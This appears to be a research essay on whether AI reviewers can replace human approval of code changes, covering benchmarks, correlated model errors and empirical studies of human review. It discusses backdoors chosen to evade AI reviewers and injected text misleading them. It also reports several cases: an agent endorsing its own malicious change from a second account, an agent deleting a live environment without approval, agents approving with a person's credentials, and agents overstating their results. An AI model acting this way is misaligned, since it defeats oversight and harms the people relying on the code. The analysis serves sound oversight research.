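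PostHog's reverts have stayed at a few in a thousand while its output has grown more than sixfold in about a year, which the company finds reassuring. But adding easy changes can lower the revert rate without reducing the number of bad ones. If engineers revert 10 out of 1,000 changes, the rate is 1%. If they add 1,000 trivial changes that never fail, the rate halves, although customers suffer just as many failures as before.

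He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) raise this problem of dilution in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a study of 196,212 pull requests at an unnamed software company. They found no increase in the share of changes that were reverts as AI use spread, but caution that safer changes may be more likely to get the AI label and that revert counts miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They see their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is reasonable but does not show that AI approval does no harm.

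The study also shows how much depends on what researchers count. Changes with an AI label were 6.7 percentage points less likely than changes without one to be reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. This figure compares how often labeled and unlabeled changes undid other code, not how often engineers undid AI-written code. A company that made the same count could easily mistake it for a measure of its AI's reliability.

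Differences in size can also bias comparisons of failure rates in either direction. The AI-labelled changes in this study were larger than the others, with a median of 66 lines against 41, so any lower failure rate among AI-written changes can't be assumed to result from smaller size.

Most of the favourable evidence comes from the companies themselves, which chose what to measure and when to publish. Some also have a commercial interest. Intercom sells an AI agent, and PostHog plans to offer one of its AI reviewers to customers. Their numbers may still be accurate, but a company whose experiment went badly has little reason to write about it, so the absence of published failures is less reassuring than it might seem.

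None of these results measures deliberate sabotage. Malicious employees are rare, so even a few thousand ordinary changes may not include any attempt to get a backdoor approved. An undetected backdoor would also count as a success in the data, because nobody would have reverted it.

Vercel removes invisible characters that could carry hidden instructions to the model, never lets the agent approve changes from untrusted authors, and tests three kinds of manipulation each time it updates the system. The model can do nothing except choose between two labels. Even so, a successful attack could do more harm than Vercel claims. Vercel says the worst result would be the approval of one low-risk change, but an attacker would try to get a LOW label for a dangerous change. Nothing else in the approval process would send that change to a human unless it touched a protected path or 100 files.

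Rewind assessed 13 possible failures, including a malicious pull request, and rated the remaining risk of each as low or minimal. It based these ratings on its judgement of the system's safeguards, not on an attempt to defeat them.

### Was human review already failing?

The companies reply that mandatory human review was not accomplishing much either, which is a good answer to many of these objections. At Vercel, people had approved 18% of pull requests in under five minutes, and over half of human approvals had carried no comment. Vercel concludes that mandatory review was "already theater". Intercom argues that when agents produce code faster than people can read it, reviewers start to approve without reading, and that it is better for a company to face this openly than to drift into it.

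Independent research supports part of this. In a study of one company, He and colleagues found that about half of the pull requests had a silent human approval, both before and after AI tools became common there. A company that compares AI approval with review by an ideal colleague who reads every line may be assuming more careful human review than it actually has.

A lack of comments is still an imperfect sign that a review failed. Even among low-risk changes at Vercel, which the company considers safe to merge unread, 30% of the voluntary reviews contained comments.

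Vercel's better argument is that people now spend their time where it matters more. Reviewers went from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and the wait for a first review of large, high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to nine. The share of high-risk changes on which reviewers raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. This may be because reviewers had more time, or because the agent had begun to post a warning on each of these changes, which would prompt people to think about security even with the same workload. If the warnings caused the rise, Vercel could have gained much of the benefit by adding them and keeping human review for everything.

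Even careless review may also deter people in a way that comment counts don't measure. Under the old rule, Alice could not be sure how closely Bob would read her change. With a published list of low-risk categories, she can often tell in advance that no human will read it before it merges.

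## How much independent checking does an AI reviewer add?

In a large 2026 test, the best AI reviewer found about 72% of known bugs in changes to open-source projects. Its value as a second party depends on how often it finds bugs the author missed, which that figure does not measure. If Alice and her coding agent would have caught the same 72% before opening the pull request, the reviewer would make her shop no safer.

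### When both parties miss a fault

Let m₁ be the chance that the author misses a fault and m₂ the chance that the reviewer misses it. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss it is m₁ × m₂. In practice some faults are hard for everyone, so misses tend to coincide. A correlation, ρ, measures this tendency. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both parties miss exactly the same faults. The chance that both miss is then:

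m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Suppose each party misses 30% of faults. If their misses are independent, 9% of faults get past both (0.3 × 0.3). If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, that share rises by 12.6 percentage points (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7) to 21.6%. The 30% miss rate and the 0.6 correlation are hypothetical.

In both cases, the reviewer finds 70% of all faults. But of every 30 faults the author misses, the independent reviewer catches 21 and the correlated one only about eight. A company that tests only the reviewer's overall accuracy would not notice the difference.

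### How many faults do AI reviewers find?

The 72% figure comes from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* by Yang, He and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Microsoft, GitHub's owner. They collected 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had spotted half of the bugs before the change was merged, and the rest were merged and fixed later. Each AI reviewer received the original change, its title and description, and the repository as it stood at the time, with no hint that there was a bug. It scored a hit if one of its top five findings matched the known bug.

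Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those that had got through review. Each of its reviews cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. It averaged 71.9% across the two groups of bugs, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, which is five months older, so these figures may soon be out of date.

The 64.2% figure is the better guide to what an AI reviewer adds, because those bugs had already got past the author and any human reviewer. The researchers built the benchmark so that human reviewers had caught half of the bugs. Human reviewers and Opus 5 missed the same 17.9% of bugs, compared with the 14.1% expected if their misses were independent, which gives a rough correlation between human and AI misses of about 0.17. This is encouragingly low, though the benchmark can only include bugs that somebody eventually found. Many of the changes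 also date from before coding agents, so the estimate is weak evidence about AI review of AI-written code.

Scores fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from two large private repositories. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the diff itself, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. The rest required knowledge of other files or of how the system behaves when it runs. The difference in visibility explained only about a fifth of the drop in scores. The drop may also have occurred because the models had seen some of the open-source code, and perhaps the later fixes, in training, but could not have seen the private code. Alice's shop would be wise to expect results closer to those from the private repositories.

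Across six leading models, the AI reviewers opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of reviews but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. They did worse on larger changes and on changes that mixed several kinds of files, which supports the size limits that companies such as Intercom have set.

Results were much worse on an earlier benchmark, *SWE-PRBench* (March 2026), where none of eight models found more than 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. Some of the difference is due to weaker models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, but the benchmarks also use different standards. Human review comments include matters of taste, and an AI reviewer can do useful work without raising the same points. Yang and colleagues kept only comments about bugs that the code's author then fixed.

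### False alarms

Yang and colleagues did not measure false alarms. Opus 5 reported around six findings per review, so a team that blocked every change with a finding would block almost everything. The team has to decide which findings are serious enough to block a merge, and a more lenient threshold lets more real faults through. A hit rate measured on findings is therefore an optimistic estimate of the share of faults an AI approver would stop.

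The best recent evidence on false findings comes from audits of whole repositories. In *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026), ten models searched 20 repositories for bugs, and a panel of AI judges checked a sample of the findings from nine of the models. The panel judged about 85% of the sample to be real bugs. It agreed with a human grader on 93% of the findings on which both reached a verdict. For three of the models, only 64–73% of the findings were valid.

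Most of these real bugs did not matter much to the software's maintainers. At most 8.1% of any model's findings matched a bug that maintainers fixed in the following 18 months. Some of the others may have been important bugs that nobody had noticed. Still, a reviewer that blocks changes over real but trivial bugs gives engineers a reason to override it, even when it has found a serious one.

### What developers do with the comments

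Companies that use AI reviewers often measure how many of the comments developers act on. At the company studied in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), developers accepted 73.8% of them. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) cites an estimate of about 40% for a Google tool that flags violations of the company's written coding advice. In a one-week trial of the security reviewer *iCodeReviewer* (2025) on one production line, developers acted on 84% of its comments on C and C++ code and 71% of those on Java.

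These acceptance rates are evidence that the tools are useful, but they are a poor basis for letting a tool approve changes. An approver's most dangerous errors are the faults it misses, and acceptance rates don't count those. A reviewer that commented only on obvious mistakes could have every comment accepted while missing every difficult bug.

Even an accepted comment may not lead to a fix. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) distinguishes between applying a suggested edit, closing a discussion and fixing the underlying fault. A developer can close a discussion just so the code can be merged.

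Dealing with the comments also takes time. At the company with the 73.8% rate, the average time to close a pull request rose from just under six hours to eight hours and 20 minutes after the company introduced the reviewer, although in one project the average fell by about half.

### Do models make the same mistakes?

When an agent writes the change and an AI reviews it, the correlation that matters is between the errors of two AI systems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides early evidence from multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random among the three wrong options. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even when those came from different companies.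 The 60% measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, whereas ρ in the formula depends on how often they are wrong together, so the 60% can't be used as ρ.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models and likewise found that their mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. The researchers also had models mark other models' answers without an answer key. The markers favoured models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from a model in Meta's Llama family, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). A code reviewer with the same tendency would be more likely to approve mistakes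 that it would have made itself.

Newer experiments have found shared mistakes in code. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers working separately had made overlapping mistakes. This time, coding agents wrote 48 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, using models from several companies and three programming languages. The researchers ran every version on a million inputs. On 429 of them, at least two versions failed, compared with about 115 if failures had been independent. Among the 21 versions that failed at all, 121 of the 210 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

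Many of these versions contained the same geometric mistake. They calculated the circle that passes through three points, when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Ambiguous wording in the specification caused some of the other shared failures. Similarly, an agent and a reviewer from different companies could both misread a request from Alice that is vague about which price to refund.

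Using different models helps somewhat. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 mostly small or older models on 224 programming problems, then combined their solutions by majority vote. Groups of five solutions achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% when all five came from one model. Failures overlapped most on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted values, which are also easy for an author to forget.

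Paina and colleagues found a similar pattern when models searched for bugs instead of writing code. They ran one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, nine times on the same repositories. Other models found 87% of the bugs that Luna found every time but only 5% of those it never found, so a second model helped little with the bugs Luna consistently missed.

The models also had similar strengths. Compared with the bugs that maintainers fixed, their findings included nearly twice the share of wrong calculations and comparisons, but less than half the share of failures to handle a kind of input the code was supposed to support. A human reviewer may therefore complement an AI author better than a second AI does.

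### Does a fresh session or another vendor's model help?

The easiest way to make a review more independent is to start the reviewer in a new session, without the conversation in which the agent wrote the code. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the MATS research programme and Anthropic, had models rate whether fixes for real software problems were correct. In a fresh session, a model had a 99% chance of rating a working fix above a broken one. This fell to 92% when the fix appeared earlier in the same conversation as the model's own work, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated the fix in one reply. Ratings rose mainly for broken fixes, which are the ones a reviewer needs to reject. Telling a model in a fresh session that it had written the code had little effect.

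Other research has found less benefit. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reported that models found more errors in a fresh session. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a later paper by the same author, re-examined the data and found that the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. A fresh session is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and removes one known source of bias, but it can't correct a misconception that the model has in every session.

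A model may also favour its own style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solutions to small programming problems over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while two other judges chose Claude's about 64% of the time. Much of this preference came from favouring code with written explanations, and it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers standardised the code's appearance. A reviewer from another company might favour well-explained code just as much, so changing vendors would not necessarily prevent a tidy but faulty change from being approved.

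*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested author and reviewer together on 116 programming contest problems. One model wrote a solution. A reviewer then read the problem and the solution, without running the code, and returned the solution either unchanged or corrected. The results show how often each reviewer fixed the author's mistakes.

| Author | Reviewer | Faulty drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken |
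|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

GPT-5.5 fixed nearly two thirds of its own faulty drafts, so a model can be a useful check on itself, though some of this may be the benefit of a second attempt. Claude did somewhat better on the same drafts, but it was also the stronger programmer. When Claude was the author, GPT-5.5 fixed no more of the faulty drafts than Claude did and broke many more of the correct ones. Ten faulty drafts are too few for a firm conclusion, but a reviewer from a different vendor was clearly not always better.

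The last column is also a kind of false alarm rate. Reviewers broke between 3% and 12% of correct drafts, and in a pull request the same misjudgement could lead a reviewer to block a good change.

Song's experiment also makes it hard to separate independence from ability. It used 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 errors planted in them. Two fresh reviews by the same model together found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference could be due to chance.

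The mixed pair missed 43.3% of the errors. It would have missed 35.9% if its two reviews had been independent, which implies a correlation of about 0.31 between their misses. At that correlation, two parties who each miss 30% of faults would together miss about 15.5%, rather than the 9% expected if they were independent. The estimate is shaky because Song could not check the records of the same-model reviews against the models' original output, and the program that matched findings to errors may have made mistakes.

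Yang and colleagues also tried combining reviewers, which GitHub does in Copilot's most thorough setting. A single review by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found 57.3% of the bugs on average. Merging three of its reviews raised the share to 60.8%, and merging reviews from three different models, one of them Anthropic's, raised it to 59.8%. Both cost more than three times as much as a single review. Instructing GPT-5.6 Sol to be more comprehensive worked better than either, raising the share to about 62.7% at roughly the original cost.

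Changing models helps so little partly because every reviewer starts from the same material. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what a condition was supposed to do. The condition did something else, but every model accepted it. A reviewer can avoid this kind of error by checking what the code does. In another project, Opus 5 ran a program on nine archived web pages, found that it worked on only two, and so caught a bug that other models missed. But only 8% of the reviewers' steps involved running code. Better use of tests may therefore add more independence than another model reading the same diff.

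### Why a dishonest author is a different problem

The formula for joint misses works for honest mistakes but not for sabotage, because a dishonest author chooses faults that the reviewer is likely to miss. Suppose an AI reviewer would catch 99 out of 100 possible backdoors. If Alice picked one at random, she would probably be caught, but she can search for the one that the reviewer would miss. A more accurate reviewer makes her search harder, but her chance of success no longer equals the reviewer's average miss rate, even if the reviewer's mistakes have little correlation with her own.

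Alice also controls much of what the reviewer sees, including its instructions on some platforms. Text in a change can mislead AI reviewers. Adding a reviewer from another vendor does not reduce her control.

A reviewer can therefore be independent of Alice's control without being independent of her mistakes, or the other way round. Bob may have learned the refund rules from Alice, so he shares her misunderstandings and is a poor check on her mistakes. But he can still refuse to approve a backdoor, ask someone else what a change is for, or report her. An AI reviewer might have blind spots quite unlike Alice's but use settings that she can edit. It would then catch many of her honest mistakes but give almost no protection if she meant to do harm.

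The accuracy figures do not measure this second kind of independence. The bugs in Yang and colleagues' benchmark were ordinary mistakes, and Song's planted errors were not attempts to deceive a particular reviewer. The 72% therefore does not estimate what share of backdoors an AI reviewer would stop. To resist a dishonest author, the reviewer needs evidence that the author cannot alter. For a change to refunds, this could include tests written by other people and a copy of the refund policy that Alice has no permission to edit.

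## How carefully do humans review what agents write?

Most agent-written changes in public projects show no visible sign that a human examined them. But in projects that also receive human-written changes, most of those show no sign of it either. A company that replaces a colleague's approval with an AI's therefore often gives up less scrutiny than the two-person rule is meant to provide. It is hard to measure how much less, because careful reading leaves few traces.

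### What the public record contains

Much of the evidence comes from AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by coding agents on GitHub. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a version with 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories, collected up to August 1, 2025. The dataset also includes comments, review verdicts, commits and event timelines for 33,596 of these pull requests, from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity).

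AIDev identifies agents' work from bot accounts, labels that agent platforms add, and data in the commits, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). Agent-written changes that people submit under their own names may therefore be counted as human-written. Nearly two thirds of the 33,596 pull requests come from OpenAI's Codex and only 459 from Claude Code, so the averages mostly describe how people treat Codex's pull requests.

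*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced the AIDev dataset with 456,535 pull requests, and a later version has 2.7 million. Researchers have used different versions of the dataset and different popularity thresholds, so their sample sizes vary widely.

People also disagree about what the visible evidence in a pull request means. In *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026), two raters judged whether each of 25 pull requests contained suitable evidence of checking, such as a test that matched the code being changed. The raters' agreement was 0.154, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

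### Who comments on agents' changes?

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,616 agent-written changes with 5,574 human-written ones from the same repositories.

| | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with any recorded review | 71.08% | 65.48% |
| Reviewed changes with only AI reviewers | 57.63% | 52.93% |
| Reviewed changes with both AI and human reviewers | 34.29% | 21.86% |
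| Reviewed changes with only human reviewers | 8.08% | 25.21% |
| All changes with a visible human part in the review | 30.1% | 30.8% |

Humans took part in reviews about equally often whether a person or an agent wrote the change. The main difference is that humans were much less likely to be the only reviewers when an agent wrote it.

Humans also wrote different kinds of comments. On agent-written changes, 25.92% of human comments were commands to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with 1.63% on human-written changes. Duma and colleagues distinguish this "steering" from evaluation, but the two overlap, since a reviewer may have to find a fault before she can tell an agent to fix it. Conversely, their category for human review includes comments such as "thanks", "done" and "lgtm" (looks good to me). Equal human participation therefore doesn't show that humans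 reviewed both kinds of change with equal care.

Duma and colleagues found that 61.38% of 33,596 agent-written changes had no recorded review by anyone, human or AI. Adding the changes that only AI agents reviewed brings the share with no visible human involvement to 84%. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites the first figure as the share with no recorded human review, which understates that share.

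Even the 84% probably includes many changes that a human did look at. Duma and colleagues count a change without comments as unreviewed, although someone may have approved it silently. They analysed 39,122 comments, exactly the number in AIDev's table of general discussion comments. AIDev stores 28,875 review verdicts and 19,450 comments on particular lines of code in separate tables, so the analysis appears to leave out formal approvals and much of the detailed criticism.

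The share of agent-written changes with no recorded review, 61.38% overall, also varies widely between projects. It was only 28.92% in the repositories that Duma and colleagues used for their comparison, and works out to about 74% in the rest. The comparison repositories are probably more popular, because AIDev took its human-written changes from projects with at least 500 stars. Whether anyone comments on a change seems to depend more on the project than on whether an agent wrote it.

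In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected 364 merged agent-written changes by hand for signs that reviewers had affected the code. All the changes came from repositories with at least 500 stars. In 79.1% of them, they found neither feedback that led to a revision nor a commit by a reviewer. They found one or the other in 15.4%, and the rest were unclear.

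Peralta and colleagues describe the changes they sampled from as human-reviewed, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the 84%. They removed only changes that bots alone had reviewed, and apparently kept many that nobody had commented on. A third of the rejected changes they inspected had no visible comments or failed tests to explain the rejection.

Reviewers' involvement varied greatly by agent. They contributed to 29 of the 49 merged Copilot changes, but to only one of the 167 from Codex. Copilot opens pull requests from its own account, so someone else has to merge them. Codex's pull requests come from the account of the person using it, who usually merges them as well. That person may have corrected Codex's work before opening the pull request, which GitHub would not record, but nobody else had to agree to the change.

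### Approvals are rarer, but nearly always decisive

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied formal approvals as well as comments. They mainly studied agents' performance fixes, changes meant to make software faster or less wasteful. To compare agents with humans more broadly, they also collected pull requests of all kinds from five busy repositories for the first half of 2025. After removing bots and AI-written work from the human group, they had 1,059 agent-written and 953 human-written pull requests. A "third party" here is any account other than the one that opened the pull request.

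| | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| A third party reviewed or commented | 89% | 95% |
| A third party approved | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, among approved changes | 95% | 96% |
| Merged, among unapproved changes | 12% | 61% |
| Merged overall | 41% | 80% |

Qi and colleagues found the same pattern in a separate set of 358 performance fixes. Third parties approved 24% of the agents' fixes and 41% of the humans', but about 95% of the approved fixes in both groups were merged. The difference therefore arises mostly before or at approval. Agents may submit worse fixes, or maintainers may be less willing to spend time on agents' fixes.

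Based on the rates in the table, about 36% of merged human-written changes had no third-party approval, compared with 19% of merged agent-written ones. In most of these human cases, the author merged the change herself. At Airbyte, which makes software for moving data, a third party approved only 17 of 162 human-written changes, yet 152 were merged. If a team like this began to require an AI's approval, it would be adding a check rather than replacing an existing one.

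Nearly all the agent-written changes in the five repositories came from Devin, which opens pull requests from a bot account, so the person who requested a change counts as a third party. GitLab reasonably treats that person as the author, so the 35% figure overstates how often someone uninvolved in the request approved the change.

The 89% figure also overstates human attention. At crewAI, an open-source project for building AI agents, 220 of 283 agent-written changes had a comment from a maintainer's account saying that a crew of AI agents had done the review. For 162 of them, this was the only third-party comment. If those 162 were not counted as reviewed, the share of agent-written changes with a third-party review in the five repositories would fall to about 74%.

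One crewAI case suggests that the author's identity can matter more than the code. Devin proposed deleting two lines that, by its account, duplicated some text sent to a language model. An AI-written review appeared two minutes later, but no human approved the change, and Devin closed it after eight days without activity. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change after seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later. The approver may have known the developer or the problem. Still, no human had approved the same correct change when Devin proposed it, so a low approval rate isn't necessarily evidence of careful review.

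### What reviewers let through

Agents' code is sometimes merged even though it does not do what its description says. Qi and colleagues reran 30 of the agents' merged performance fixes. They confirmed the promised improvement in 18, found a smaller gain in three, and found no significant gain or a slowdown in nine. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the software's behavior in ways their descriptions did not mention. After one fix, a limit on how often clients could use a service stopped working properly once more than 1,024 clients were active.

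The tests that came with the fixes gave reviewers little help. Of the 28 sets of tests that would run on the old code, 17 passed there too, so they could not distinguish the fixed code from the old code. Qi and colleagues chose fixes that were easy to rerun and did not rerun human-written ones for comparison. Their results show that maintainers accept untrue claims from agents, but not that they accept them more readily from agents than from colleagues.

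Even attentive reviewers can fail to check an agent's main claim. At Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, Devin reported cutting a calculation from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds and added a test that allowed up to two seconds. Within three minutes, one maintainer, apparently the person who had requested the change, suggested lowering the limit to one second. Another maintainer approved the change about an hour later. Both had engaged with the change, and the suggestion was sensible, but neither reported measuring the speed again. Even with the lower limit, the calculation could take 14 times as long as Devin reported and still pass the test.

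Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for merged changes that introduced mistakes which later changes repaired, using an AI judge that they checked against human ratings. Within 30 days, 3.68% of merged agent-written changes had needed such a repair, compared with 2.34% of human-written ones. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a repair were 1.62 times as high for agent-written changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

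Lighter review could explain this gap, but agents may also submit more faulty code, or maintainers may watch agents' code more closely after merging it. The numbers still matter to a company that exempts agent-written changes from human review because it believes reviewers were catching little anyway. If agents' changes contain more faults, the same weak review lets more faults into production.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers apply similar knowledge to agent-written and human-written changes. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) examined 92,042 human comments on particular lines of agent-written changes. About 6.5% named existing code outside the change, for example to point out a function the agent could have used. Farrag found no robust difference from human-written changes, though his method misses many such references. The study also covers only reviewers who left comments,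 and Farrag cites earlier research in which the median pull request had no line-by-line comments, whether an agent or a human wrote it.

### What reviewers report doing

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, October 2026) surveyed 239 people with code review experience. Respondents answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written changes, and reported being stricter with the AI-written ones.

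| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly after reasoning through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block a change if they can't resolve a doubt in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve it anyway and note the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

Respondents also gave higher priority to running the code themselves when AI had written it, and 20.5% would rewrite part of the difficult logic to check it, compared with 11.1% for human-written code. Fewer would ask for clarification (50.0% for AI-written code, 70.9% for human-written), perhaps because the person who prompted the agent can't always explain the code.

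These habits are sensible and consistent with the lower approval rates that Qi and colleagues found. But they are hard to reconcile with the many agent-written changes that are merged without a visible question. Respondents may have described how they would like to review, especially since the survey asked them to compare humans with AI. The survey may also have attracted unusually engaged reviewers. Rahman and colleagues recruited partly by writing to developers who had posted review comments in projects that used agents, so people who approve silently were less likely to be invited. Respondents were also describing how they review other people's submissions, while many Codex users merge their own.

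*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports further answers from what appears to be the same survey, so the two papers are not independent evidence. If the automated tests passed, 52.3% of respondents would probably accept a human's restructuring of code without further explanation, compared with 19.7% for an AI's. The wording and order of the questions may have exaggerated this gap.

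Some respondents also said they used to explain the reasons for a requested change so that the author would learn, but responded to AI-written submissions with short instructions or a checklist. This saves time if nobody receiving the review would remember the explanation. However, a human review of an agent's change can then catch a mistake without spreading knowledge of the code, which was one of the original reasons for having reviews.

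Experiments have found a smaller difference than the survey did. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), participants rated four pieces of code, three of them with planted bugs. The researchers randomly varied whether the author appeared to be junior or senior and whether they had used AI. Ratings depended on seniority but not on AI use. Rahman and colleagues cite another experiment, by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed edit. An AI label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect edits when the code was complex. Reviewers may therefore sincerely distrust AI and still judge a particular piece of code much as they would without the label.

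### Does an AI's review change what the human catches?

Many teams now have an AI comment on a change before a human sees it. This could help the human reviewer, who no longer has to look for simple errors and can think about questions such as whether a shop's refund policy makes sense. It could also lead the reviewer to assume that the AI has covered everything. The reviewer would then more often miss the same problems as the AI, so human approval would add less protection.

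A direct test would plant bugs in some changes, show the AI's findings to half the reviewers before they began, and count the bugs each group caught. Two randomised trials from late 2024 come fairly close. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that reviewers who saw AI-generated patches responding to their own comments took longer to review changes, because they felt responsible for checking the patches as well as the author's code. The delay disappeared when the researchers collapsed the patches so that reviewers saw them only on request.

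These reviewers treated the AI's output as extra work rather than as a reason to relax. But the trials measured time, not how many bugs reviewers found, and the AI responded to comments the humans had already made. Reviewers might relax if an AI has just declared a change safe. Without better evidence, a team that wants two separate judgements could hide the AI's findings until Bob has submitted his own. The AI would save him less time, but he could still read its comments before the change is merged.

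### Reviewing and accepting

A person accepts a change when she lets it into the codebase, whether or not she has reviewed it. To review it, she has to form her own judgement, which could have led her to refuse. She can click the same "approve" button in either case, and a platform can record only some of the differences between accepting and reviewing.

| Sign of a real review | What a platform can record | What remains uncertain |
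|---|---|---|
| Time spent | When the pull request opened and when someone approved it | How much of that time the approver spent reading |
| Questions and objections | Comments, and any revisions that followed | Whether a silent approver had doubts and resolved them alone |
| Trying the code | Results of automated tests | What the approver ran on her own computer |
| Reading the final version | Which revision the approval applies to | Whether she read that revision |
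| Ability to explain the change | A written explanation, if the team asks for one | Whether she understands it or had an AI write it |

Time to approval is most useful for catching the extremes. An approval ten seconds after a 500-line change appears is almost certainly not a review, but someone who approves after two days may also have spent only ten seconds reading. A good question in the comments shows that somebody thought about the change, but comment-free approvals, like those at Vercel, are weak evidence of how carefully anyone reviewed it.

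The name on an approval is a reliable record of who approved the code only if nobody else can use that person's account. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial technology start-up where agents submitted approvals with a person's credentials. GitHub would attribute such an approval to that person even if she had never seen the code.

For AI-written code, reviewers in the survey valued their own reasoning through the critical cases most as evidence, but that reasoning leaves no record unless they write it down. A team could ask approvers to write which case worried them most and how they checked it. This takes a minute for someone who has done the review, but an AI can also write a convincing answer in seconds. A conversation is harder to fake, so a manager could pick a few approved changes each month and ask the approver about a specific case, such as what happens when a customer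 returns half an order. She would soon learn whether the approver had reviewed the refund code or only accepted it.

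## What has gone wrong when an agent acted without a real second party?

In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon reportedly caused a 13-hour outage while working with an engineer's permissions, which let it change a live system without a second person's approval. Amazon disputes much of the reporting. In July 2026, during a test by a British government institute, another agent proposed a malicious change to an outside project and endorsed it from a second account, so the apparent second party was the author. The account of the test comes from the institute itself.

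### The AWS outage

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers a tool called Cost Explorer that shows customers their spending. In mid-December 2025 the tool stopped working in one of AWS's two regions (groups of data centres) in mainland China. Two months later the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

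According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper also reported that nobody had stopped the tool because AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of their operators, with the same permissions, and the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

On February 20, Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It told the technology news site The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected.

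| | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the outage | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| What the agent did | Deleted and recreated the environment | Neither confirmed nor denied |
| Why nothing stopped it | The agent had its operator's permissions and needed no second approval | The engineer's role was misconfigured |
| Another outage involving AI | Yes, with a tool called Amazon Q Developer | No second event affected AWS |
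| Remedy | Mandatory peer review for production access, and staff training | Mandatory peer review for production access, among other safeguards |

Amazon therefore accepts that the outage happened, that someone had too much access and that AI tools were involved, though it called their involvement a coincidence. The report of the deletion comes from the newspaper's anonymous sources, and TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement did not address it. Amazon also did not say outright that the engineer had acted without a second approval, but it made peer review mandatory afterwards, which strongly suggests that engineers could previously act without one.

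A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that there had been at least two outages, which the employee called "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon first responded that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false". Neither statement rules out an incident elsewhere in the company.

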